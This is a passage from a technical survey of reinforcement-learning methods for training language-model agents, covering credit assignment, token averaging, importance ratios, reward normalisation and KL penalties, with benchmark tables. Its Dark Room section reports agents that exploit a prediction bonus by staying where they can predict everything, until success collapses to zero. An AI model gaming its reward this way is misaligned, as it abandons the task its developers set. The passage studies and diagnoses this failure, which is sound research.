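If only the final outcome counted, A and B would get the same weight. Here B gets a smaller penalty, and its premature finish is penalized more than the useful turns before it. Reading the list earns no reward but gets as much credit as the next turn, because it comes before all the progress. Each progress turn gets 0.17 more credit than the turn after it.

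Without attempt C, GRPO would learn nothing from A and B, while ProCredit would still score B higher. This was common in training. Of the groups in which every attempt failed, 54.9% with the 4B model and 38.6% with the 9B model contained attempts that differed in progress.

In the main ablation, Ma and colleagues scored every attempt by outcome plus progress and varied only whether credit was assigned per attempt, per turn or per token. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

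| Credit goes to | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Attempt, outcome and progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Turns grouped by checks passed (GiGPO) | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Token | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| Turn (ProCredit) | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| Turn, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Adding progress to the attempt's score does little. Crediting that progress to individual turns adds 6.1 points at 4B, 3.4 at 9B and 2.2 at 35B. The attempt's score and the return from a given turn onward differ only by the progress made before that turn, which was already fixed when the agent acted. The two rules therefore push the policy in the same direction on average for each task, so the gain comes from the update. This is one of the cleanest measurements of an update difference in agents, although three runs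 per method leave some uncertainty. At 4B, the standard deviation between runs was 4.1 points for attempt-level credit and 0.5 for turn-level credit.

The token result is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues estimate a separate value for each token, but Ma and colleagues' version spreads a turn's progress reward evenly along its tokens. The return for token k of n excludes k/n of that reward, so the last token gets none of it through the turn-level part. The last tokens of a command may contain the decisive detail, such as the time 06:00, and the rule may leave out credit for that detail, which makes it a biased estimate. The 8-point deficit at 4B is therefore weak evidence about token-level credit in general, and it disappears at 35B.

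GiGPO used the same progress rewards and compared each turn only with other turns at which the same checks had passed. In theory, this is a better baseline than one average for the whole task. But the groups had a median size of only 6.6 turns, and the agent could still face different decisions at turns in the same group.

ProCredit beat the best outcome-only method by 4.1 points at 4B. At 35B, four methods finished near 78%. On a harder test set that included unfamiliar apps, ProCredit led by 3.9 points at 4B and by between 1 and 2 points at 35B. It also beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points on ToolSandbox, a second environment, but that test had only 21 tasks.

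Lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.95 reduced ProCredit's scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three sizes. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the length penalty that discounting creates, since each extra turn reduces the value of the reward still ahead by 5%. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit in more than 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded. Recalculating credit for the same attempts with γ = 1 reduced this share to between 5% and 16%.

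The trained agents became quicker and less reliable, as these figures for the 9B model show.

| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 95.2% | 14.0 | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 78.7% | 18.0 | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 19.4% | 24.1 | 9.8% |

Part of this difference comes from the objective, since a discounted objective trades some successes for speed. Multiplying each success rate by 0.95 for every turn after the first gives a rough check. By this measure, the discounted agent scores slightly higher on easy tasks (0.45 to 0.43), the same on medium tasks (0.27), and lower on hard tasks (0.03 to 0.04). On hard tasks, training therefore seems to have favored speed more than the discounted objective justifies. The two parts of the training weight also corresponded to different objectives, because the attempt's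 score was not discounted.

Ma and colleagues tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. Accuracy did not drop at 4B, but it still fell by about 4 points at each of the larger sizes.

ProCredit keeps the reward for partial progress at the end of an attempt, although the shaping theorem requires cancelling it. If some policy can complete the task every time, the best policy stays the same. If none can, the objective changes. Suppose one policy completes a task half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, for an average score of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Another completes it 40% of the time and otherwise passes two of three checks, for an average of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.80. The second policy scores higher under ProCredit even though it completes the task less often.

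The method also needs checks that can run in the middle of a task. It offers little more than GRPO when there are only one or two checks, or when they all pass on the last turn. It treats all checks as equally important and ignores their order. Its improvement over GRPO shrinks as models fail less often, though harder tasks might restore it.

### Do outcome rewards reinforce flawed steps?

Many of these methods are motivated by the same problem, which is that GRPO rewards every step of a successful attempt, including bad ones such as pointless repetitions. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* that this cannot be why bad steps persist through training.

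Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability q, and the mistake raises the chance of failure from p to p + r. Attempts with the mistake succeed with probability 1 − p − r, and the average over all attempts is 1 − p − qr. The difference is −r(1 − q). Multiplying by how often the mistake occurs gives its expected advantage, leaving out the division by the group's spread:

qr(q − 1)

This is negative unless the mistake is harmless or certain. In the bug example, patching at once has q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, which gives −0.05, the same as the average push towards testing in the first table. GRPO rewards the mistake in attempts that succeed by luck and punishes it more in the others.

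Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a mistake's expected advantage is negative. It can be positive if the mistake occurs mainly in attempts that were going well anyway. Suppose an agent reruns the tests only after it has found the bug. From that point, it succeeds 85% of the time if it reruns them and 95% of the time if it doesn't, while the group average is 70%. Rerunning has an expected advantage of +0.15, but skipping the rerun has one of +0.25. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, the average update still lowers the probability of rerunning. The derivation at the start of this section shows that this always happens when the agent can adjust its choice in that situation separately from its choices elsewhere.

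A neural network cannot fully separate its updates for similar inputs, and Liu and colleagues identify this as the underlying problem. In ALFWorld, one turn's input differs from the next by a single observation, and the same few commands keep recurring, so training on one example also changes the probabilities in similar ones. They measured this effect, which they call gradient coupling, by updating the model on one input and action and checking how the probabilities for other pairs changed. The effect was strongest for the same action with a different input. Rewarding "open the drawer" where it is useful can therefore make it more likely where it is useless.

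The penalty on a mistake is largest at q = 0.5 and shrinks as the mistake becomes habitual. With r = 0.2, it is 0.05 at q = 0.5 but 0.018 at q = 0.9. If similar good actions exert a constant upward push of 0.03, a mistake that starts below about 82% settles near 18%, while one that starts higher keeps becoming more frequent. This is a reason to remove bad habits before reinforcement learning begins, for example by fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

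In these experiments, repeated actions were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so GRPO should have suppressed them. But the share of situations in which the model repeated itself at least five times out of ten rose during training.

The remedy trains the agent to classify actions as good or bad alongside its normal task, so that it represents good and bad actions differently. It also adds the agent's own criticisms to later prompts. The table gives success rates averaged over familiar and new tasks. For ALFWorld, it also gives the result on new kinds of task.

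| Model and method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new kinds | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 80.8 | 69.7 | 49.0 |
| 1.5B, GRPO with classification | 86.5 | 81.5 | 54.5 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 87.0 | 79.8 | 53.4 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO with classification | 90.1 | 83.9 | 57.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | 89.7 | 85.1 | 57.7 |
| 7B, GRPO with classification | 92.0 | 89.8 | 63.5 |

These gains are consistent with the coupling account, but they could have other causes. Some of the labels for good actions came from a stronger model, DeepSeek V3, so the remedy also adds step-level supervision. GiGPO, which changes how credit is assigned, helped the smaller model about as much as classification did. Neither caveat affects the mathematical result that outcome rewards do not favour flawed steps on average. Step-level credit can still help by reducing noise, or by making the penalty on a mistake large enough to outweigh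 the coupling.

### What developers use for long tasks

Some developers have returned to critics as tasks have grown longer. Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The tasks were so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which it could not easily average. PPO's critic scores each attempt individually, so it needs no group. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the successor's training as a larger version of the same recipe. The model learns from attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch, and long attempts are again split into shortened segments.

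The stated reason is therefore practical, and is more about how to compare segments than about which turns deserve credit. GRPO can still be used when an attempt is split. Yin and colleagues compute one advantage for the complete attempt and give it to every segment.

The KwaiKAT team chose PPO for a coding agent, and its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists coarse credit assignment among the problems of long tasks. The agent's critic is asymmetric, which normally means that it receives information the agent lacks. The equivalence still holds if that information is limited to hidden facts about the situation, but a critic that also received information about an action's consequences could cancel the credit the action should get.

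Neither company's account includes a controlled comparison of PPO with GRPO, and in smaller experiments, methods with a critic do not always perform better. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compares the two on tasks of increasing length that give a reward only at the end.

| Turns the task requires | PPO | GRPO | Agentic ESOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 62.5 |
| 15 | collapsed | 40.6 | 53.1 |

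PPO performed best on the shortest tasks and failed on the longest, the opposite of what the developers' choices would suggest. A critic has to learn its values from the same rare successes as the agent, so its estimates may never become useful in a small training run. The best method at 15 turns was an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to the model's parameters and keeps those that score well, without assigning credit to individual actions.

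## Normalising rewards and averaging over tokens

After assigning credit, the training code rescales it before updating the model. The code usually averages over tokens and corrects for attempts written by a slightly older version of the model. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a single task with one-token attempts, averaging divides by 1, the correction has only one possible form, and the standard deviation affects only the size of the update. Agents' attempts have many tokens and vary widely in length, and for them each of these operations can change what the model learns.

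### Averaging over tokens

Write Aᵢ for the advantage of attempt i, Lᵢ for its length in tokens, N for the number of attempts in the group, and gᵢₜ for the gradient of the log-probability of token t. Leaving out the limits on update size, three common methods compute:

- GRPO: (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ gᵢₜ
- DAPO: (1/ΣᵢLᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ gᵢₜ
- Dr. GRPO: (1/N)(1/C) Σᵢ Σₜ (Rᵢ − group mean) gᵢₜ, where C is a constant

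GRPO averages the token loss within each attempt and then across attempts. *DAPO* averages it over all tokens in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides the summed token loss by a fixed number, such as the maximum length, and does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group has successes of 100 and 400 tokens and failures of 400 and 1,600 tokens. The table gives each token's weight, multiplied by 1,000, with C set to 2,000.

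| Method | 100-token success | 400-token success | 400-token failure | 1,600-token failure | Share of weight on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.50 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −0.16 | 50% |
| DAPO | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 80% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 80% |

Under GRPO, a token in the short success gets four times the weight of one in the long success, and a token in the long failure gets a quarter of the penalty of one in the short failure. Training therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight all tokens in a group equally. Unlike Dr. GRPO, DAPO gives tokens less weight on tasks with long attempts, because its divisor is larger for those tasks.

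For a single answer to a maths problem, GRPO's averaging is an update difference. Correct answers always get a positive weight and wrong ones a negative weight, so a policy that always answers correctly remains best. With an agent, the length of an attempt can depend on how things turn out after a decision, and then the averaging can change which plan training settles on. In the bug example, suppose testing first always takes 200 tokens. Patching at once takes 100 tokens if the patch works, but if it doesn't, the agent keeps trying and gives up after 1,000. With a group mean of 0.7, the average weights on the choice of plan, before division by the spread, are

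- patching at once: 0.6 × 0.3/100 − 0.4 × 0.7/1,000 ≈ 0.0015
- testing first: 0.8 × 0.3/200 − 0.2 × 0.7/200 = 0.0005

Patching at once has the higher weight at every mean between 0.6 and 0.8 because its failures are so long that they have very little effect. Training therefore moves towards it even though it repairs fewer bugs.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO held the length down, and its wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter than GRPO's. Liu and colleagues also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divide by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that developers copied this from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text fills a window of the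 same length.

*R²PO* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller measurement, covering only 100 school maths problems. 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212.

*DAPO* gives a second reason for averaging over all tokens. Very long answers often contain gibberish or repetition, which GRPO hardly penalises. Switching to this average raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42, but it made training more stable.

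### Measurements of aggregation bias

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that averaging over all tokens has a bias of its own. If failures are longer than successes, they take up more of the update, as in the 80% in the table. For right-or-wrong rewards with k successes, the update is proportional to

√(k(N − k)) · (L₊ g₊ − L₋ g₋) / ΣᵢLᵢ

where L₊ and L₋ are the average lengths of successes and failures, and g₊ and g₋ are the average token gradients. GRPO's version has no L₊ and L₋ in the bracket, but it gives every answer equal weight whatever its length. Their own method averages over tokens separately among successes and among failures, then weights the two averages by the number of attempts in each. In the group above, each token of a success would get 1.00 and each token of a failure −0.25.

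They trained two models on two sets of maths problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. The table gives average accuracy on six test sets, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

| Model and training set | Per answer (GRPO) | All tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
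| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Many of these gaps are under a point. The clearest pattern is that, with the smaller model, averaging over all tokens lost the most accuracy between the peak and the end. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to answer length. The 7B model's answers varied more in length, which hurts per-answer averaging, while the 1.7B model had a larger length gap between right and wrong answers, which hurts averaging over all tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) supports the explanation for per-answer averaging. That method was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt vary widely in length, and stable on a distilled model whose answers vary less.

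"Bias" here means an imbalance between successes and failures. The exact policy gradient has the same imbalance because it sums over tokens. Balanced averaging departs from that gradient to make updates steadier, though it departs less than GRPO does. All successes in a group share one weight per token and all failures share another, so in a large group the plan that succeeds more often (testing first, in the bug example) still gets the higher weight.

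These measurements all come from single answers. Agents often fail by running to their turn limit, so length could well vary more in agent tasks and differ more between successes and failures.

### Importance ratios

Generating attempts is slow, so developers usually make several updates from one batch. *DAPO* made 16. After the first update, the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the attempts. The code corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by an importance ratio:

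rₜ = π_new(token t ∣ text before it) / π_old(token t ∣ text before it)

A token counts double if the new model is twice as likely to write it as the old model was. PPO and GRPO also clip this probability ratio, so they stop pushing a token's probability further once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

This correction is exact for a one-token answer but incomplete later in an attempt, because the new model may also be more or less likely to reach that point. Suppose the old model tests first with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.75. After reading the output, the old model chooses a certain patch with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.2. The new model therefore reaches this patch 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times as often, so the right weight for the choice of patch is 1.8.

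| Ratio | Formula | Weight on testing | Weight on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token (GRPO) | rₜ | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Full product | r₁r₂ … r_L | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | (r₁r₂ … r_L)^(1/L) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Cumulative (CTPO) | r₁r₂ … rₜ | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The tool's replies drop out of all these formulas, as they do from the policy gradient.

The full product of the ratios is correct on average. The later ratio of 1.2 is unnecessary for the decision to test, but such ratios average to 1 over the old model's attempts, so including them adds noise without bias. The noise can be enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

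*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025) replaces the product with its geometric mean, which is 1.01 in that case, and applies it to the whole answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that when the reward applies to the whole answer, the correction should too. The geometric mean is much less noisy than the product, but it is no longer the exact correction.

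GSPO was designed partly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small update can send a token to different parameters and sharply change the token's ratio. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that this can stop GRPO from converging unless the code replays the old model's routing. It reports that GSPO does not need the replay because the likelihood of a whole answer fluctuates much less. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes token-level training as a first-order approximation to the answer-level objective, and changes in routing make that approximation more likely to fail. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for long agent tasks because of its stability.

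GSPO's benefit may come from clipping whole answers instead of single tokens, rather than from the ratio itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) kept that clipping but removed the ratio, and the learning curve mostly overlapped with GSPO's on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. However, *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning.

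Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GSPO also keeps GRPO's length bias. The gradient of its geometric mean contains the factor 1/L, where L is the answer's length. With the usual clipping limits, GSPO also discards more failures than successes, so successes dominate the update and the preference for short successes prevails. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model, answers shrank under GSPO and grew under GRPO. Adding harder maths problems to the training data made GSPO's answers grow too, so the loss is only one influence on length. Multiplying each answer's term by L removes the factor, and this raised AIME 2024 accuracy over GSPO by up to 2.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9% with a 30-billion-parameter one.

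Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, use a cumulative ratio, which multiplies the token ratios only up to the current token. They prove that this gives the exact gradient when each token has its true advantage, with lower variance than the full product. When the two models are close, the full product has about L/t times the variance at token t of an L-token response, or about ten times at token 100 of 1,000.

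The clipping limits also need to change, because the spread of the running sum of log ratios grows with √t if the log ratios vary independently. Fixed limits clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones. The method, CTPO, widens the limits in proportion to √t, which kept the clipped share between about 5% and 10% throughout.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to solve competition maths problems with Python in up to five turns. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions.

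| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO with fixed limits | – | 55.7 |
| CTPO | 51.4 | 58.8 |

With the 14B model, the cumulative ratio with fixed clipping limits scored only 0.2 points more than GSPO. The remaining 3.1 points came from the wider limits, mostly on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 55.5 to 65.0. This fits the finding that clipping matters more than the ratio.

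The proof also does not quite cover the method as used. CTPO, like GRPO, gives every token the score of the finished attempt. That score reflects how the old model continues after that token, and the cumulative ratio does not correct for this.

Differences between ratios are update differences. They disappear if the code makes one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1.

### Dividing by the group's spread

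Dividing all advantages for one task by the same positive number changes only the size of the update. With several tasks, each has its own divisor, the standard deviation of its rewards. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate p, this is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Dividing by it therefore gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias.

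*What Broke & Why* describes such tasks as getting larger advantages than tasks with even odds, but this is true only of the rare outcome. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, compared with +1 and −1 when four succeed. The average absolute advantage is 0.66 in the uneven group and 1 in the even one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these averages would be 0.22 and 0.5, so the division narrows the relative gap but doesn't reverse it.

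The reweighting can change which policy is best when tasks compete for the same parameters, even in single-step training. In large groups, dividing by √(p(1 − p)) has the same effect as maximising 2 arcsin(√p) for each task instead of p, because the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Suppose one policy succeeds at two tasks 50% and 70% of the time, and another 15% and 99% of the time. The first has the higher average, 60% against 57%. But the arcsine scores add up to 3.55 for the first and 3.74 for the second, so the second ranks higher under GRPO's implicit objective.

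A different problem arises when every attempt fails and the reward includes a small bonus. Suppose four failed attempts at a bug receive bonuses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 2.5 and the spread 1.118, so their scores are

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34

If the developer makes the bonus a hundred times smaller, the totals are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the spread is 0.01118, and the scores don't change. If the fourth attempt then succeeds and earns 10 more, the three failures score about −0.58 each, differing by only 0.002 from one to the next. A small bonus therefore affects the scores much more when every attempt in the group fails than when one succeeds.

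Correct potential-based shaping avoids this if the code scores whole attempts with γ = 1. The shaping bonus then has the same total for every attempt at a task, so subtracting the mean removes it. The bonus remains if the final potential is not zero or if the code normalises steps separately.

### The Dark Room study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies a reward with both of these features. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't find a dark room and stay there.

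In this study, the agent had to predict its next observation at every step, including where it would be and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with what happened and gave an accuracy Φₜ between 0 and 1. The step's reward was

0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

In ALFWorld, success earned 10 and failure 0. The prediction rewards telescope, so they add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, a hundredth of the reward for success. Wang points out that the shaping theorem does not apply, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions, but a total this small still looks harmless.

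The code treated every step as a separate sample and computed the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all attempts at a task, up to 4 × 50 = 200 values, so it never used the small telescoped total. Pooling also allows more extreme normalised scores, because the maximum among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four attempts and about 14 for 200 steps. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction. They stayed around 0.1 without division by the standard deviation.

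Wang proves two propositions about such groups. Let sᵢ be attempt i's total change in prediction accuracy, λ the coefficient (0.1 above) and pᵢ its penalty for invalid actions. The reward is a constant plus λsᵢ − pᵢ. The first proposition covers the case where the prediction term accounts for most of the spread. The advantage is then approximately

(sᵢ − mean of s) / (spread of s)

and λ has cancelled. The second covers the case where the agents' accuracies hardly differ any more. The prediction term then stops contributing, and the penalty for invalid actions takes over the advantage. The propositions use attempts for simplicity, but the same algebra holds for pooled steps. The cancellation has a limit, because with a small enough λ the penalties dominate the spread.

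Three sizes of Qwen3 all collapsed in ALFWorld. The success rates come from 140 games after training.

| Model | Success without the reward | Success with the reward | First check with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.9% | 0.0% | Step 30 |
| 4B | 42.9% | 0.7% | Step 85 |
| 8B | 45.0% | 0.0% | Step 65 |

The two larger models improved at first, peaking at 34% and 41%, and then declined. By the end, prediction accuracy was 1.000 and episodes ran to the 50-step limit, because the agents had learned to stay where they could predict everything. Wang describes a loop in which groups where every attempt fails magnify the prediction reward, the agent moves towards familiar states, and fewer successes produce more failed groups. The share of failed groups rose to 100% in a run that tracked it.

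Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help. The magnified advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and the final success rate was 0% or 1%. Training also collapsed with groups of 8 and 16 attempts.

To find the cause, Wang changed one ingredient at a time in the 4B model.

| Prediction reward | Division by spread | Groups with no success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept | 42.9% |
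| Yes | Yes | Kept | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | Kept | 52.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 40.7% |
| No | No | Kept | 57.9% |

Removing any one of the prediction reward, the division or the failed groups prevents the collapse. Removing the division works best, but even then the prediction reward does not improve success. The success rate was 52.9% with the prediction reward and 57.9% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

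Results from other algorithms fit the same explanation. GiGPO, which also divides by a spread within groups, collapsed. PPO did not, and neither did REINFORCE++, which divides by the spread of the whole batch. These comparisons used one run each.

Collapsed agents did not recover when Wang trained them longer, reduced λ to zero after the decline had begun, or turned off the division afterwards. Phasing the reward out during the early improvement worked, giving about 40% success. A reward made of random noise with the same variance cut success to about 23% but did not cause a full collapse. The agent could not control the noise, so it could not exploit it.

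The same predictions did not harm the 4B model in ALFWorld when they were kept out of the reward. Wang left GRPO unchanged and added ordinary training on the correct prediction text as a separate loss. Success averaged 59.5% over three runs, compared with 44.1% over three baseline runs. But training on shuffled predictions gave 81.4% and 67.9% in two runs, and training on random words in the same format gave 87.1%. Extra passes over the data without added text gave 48.6%. The gain therefore came from the additional update, which seems to act as a regulariser, and not from learning to predict the world.

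This remedy is unreliable in other settings. With the 8B model, correct predictions led to total collapse in two of three runs and to 85.0% in the third. On WebShop, success rose by 3 points in one run and fell by 14 in another. The harm from the reward version carried over to WebShop more consistently. On a small catalogue, success fell from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%.

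The study covers one model family, one training framework and one kind of prediction reward, and many conditions were run only once. But the collapse is well supported, since it occurred in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and left the division within groups unmodified.

### The case for dividing by the spread

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on a task, speeds up learning by adapting the step size to each task. A gradient step is safe only while the slope stays roughly constant. In their model, the slope's rate of change is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Tasks with very high or very low success rates therefore allow longer steps, which the division provides.

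They prove a bound on how quickly training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. If gradients for different tasks do not interfere, dividing by the spread multiplies the average bound by 2.5 times the average spread, which improves the bound when the average spread is below 0.4. In one 7B run, the multiplier ended at 0.47. The proof assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients and one correct answer per task. In practice, gradients for different tasks were nearly independent at first and interfered more as training went on.

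On school maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, dividing by the spread led plain policy gradient by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, on a training set that the model had already largely solved, dividing by the spread made no clear difference.

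Ge and colleagues also propose a version that selects tasks in proportion to their spread. A task with a spread of 0.1 is then selected a fifth as often as one with a spread of 0.5, but each of its updates is five times as large relative to its gradient. These effects cancel, so the expected update points along the gradient of the average success rate, without the difficulty bias. This version kept a small lead at the 7B model size.

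The argument does not conflict with the Dark Room result, because it assumes that rewards only record success or failure. Under that assumption, a group of failures has no spread in reward and no gradient, so division has nothing to magnify. In the Dark Room runs, failed groups had a small spread because the bonus was small, and the size of that spread does not indicate how large a step the task allows. The two studies do differ on ordinary rewards. In ALFWorld without a prediction reward, the one run without division reached 57.9%, higher than all three runs with division.

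Magnifying a bonus in failed groups can also help. ProCredit gives partial credit for passing some of a task's checks, and GRPO's division enlarges that credit when no attempt succeeds. ProCredit's agents did not collapse, presumably because passing more checks, unlike making better predictions, brings them closer to finishing the task.

A developer can avoid the magnification by dropping failed groups, as *DAPO* does. Its filter counts correct answers, so it drops a group of failures even when length penalties give them different rewards. Adding the filter raised DAPO's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. But when an agent rarely succeeds, the filter discards much of the training data, including any that shows partial progress. In the Dark Room run that dropped failed groups, the filter removed 23% to 77% of the samples at each step.

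## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Training on a reward can move a model a long way from where it started. The model may exploit errors in a reward model, or lose abilities that the reward does not measure. Developers often discourage this by charging for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of training. In state s the divergence is

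KL(s) = Σₐ π(a∣s) · log[π(a∣s)/π_ref(a∣s)]

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise. A model that always takes an action to which the reference gives a probability of 0.37 diverges by about 1 nat, the unit used with natural logarithms. Training maximises the expected return minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO's loss is derived from the same objective.

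The code can apply the penalty in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the first case, it subtracts βρₜ from the reward at each step, where ρₜ = log[π(aₜ∣sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ∣sₜ)] is the log ratio of the action taken, so the penalty becomes part of the return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, with the answer's score on the last token and the penalty spread over all tokens. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) writes the return of a web agent in the same form. GRPO in its original form leaves the reward unchanged and adds to the loss β times an estimate of the divergence at each visited state.

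### The term that the loss version drops

With one action, the placements agree. The product rule gives

∇KL(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a∣s) · log[π(a∣s)/π_ref(a∣s)] + Σₐ ∇π(a∣s)

The second sum is 0 because probabilities add up to 1. The first equals E[ρ · ∇log π(a∣s)], which is what a policy gradient computes when ρ is part of the reward.

Over several steps, the expected total charge is D = E[ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …]. An action's weight in the policy gradient includes everything that follows it, so

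∇D = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ∣sₜ) · (ρₜ + ρₜ₊₁ + …) ]

= E[ Σₜ ∇KL(sₜ) ] + E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ∣sₜ) · (ρₜ₊₁ + ρₜ₊₂ + …) ]

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first expectation, which pulls the model towards the reference in each state it visits but does not account for how the model got there. The second expectation is the effect of an early action on later penalties. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, call these later penalties future KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the same split, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves a version of it for a method that adjusts a model's output at each token.

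Suppose a first choice leads left or right, and the reference picks each with probability 0.5. Going right leads to a state where the model's behaviour is fixed and costs 1 nat. Going left costs nothing further, and the task reward is the same everywhere. If p is the probability of going right, the total charge is

D(p) = p log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.5) + p

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = −1, so p = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. A penalty in the loss omits the final term, p, because it treats the visit to the right-hand state as given, so training settles at p = 0.5. The total divergence is 0.38 nats at p ≈ 0.27 and 0.50 nats at p = 0.5.

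The same thing happens in the bug example when the agent has learned to use test output in a way the reference model would not. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model tests first with probability 0.5. The table shows the probability of testing first to which training converges.

| Divergence after testing | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 nat | 0.73 | 0.88 |
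| 3 nats | 0.27 | 0.88 |

At 3 nats, the penalty for using the test output outweighs the 0.2 gain in success, so the agent mostly patches immediately. This is correct if divergence is undesirable wherever it occurs. But a developer who only wants to keep training stable may prefer an agent that doesn't avoid the situations where it has learned the most.

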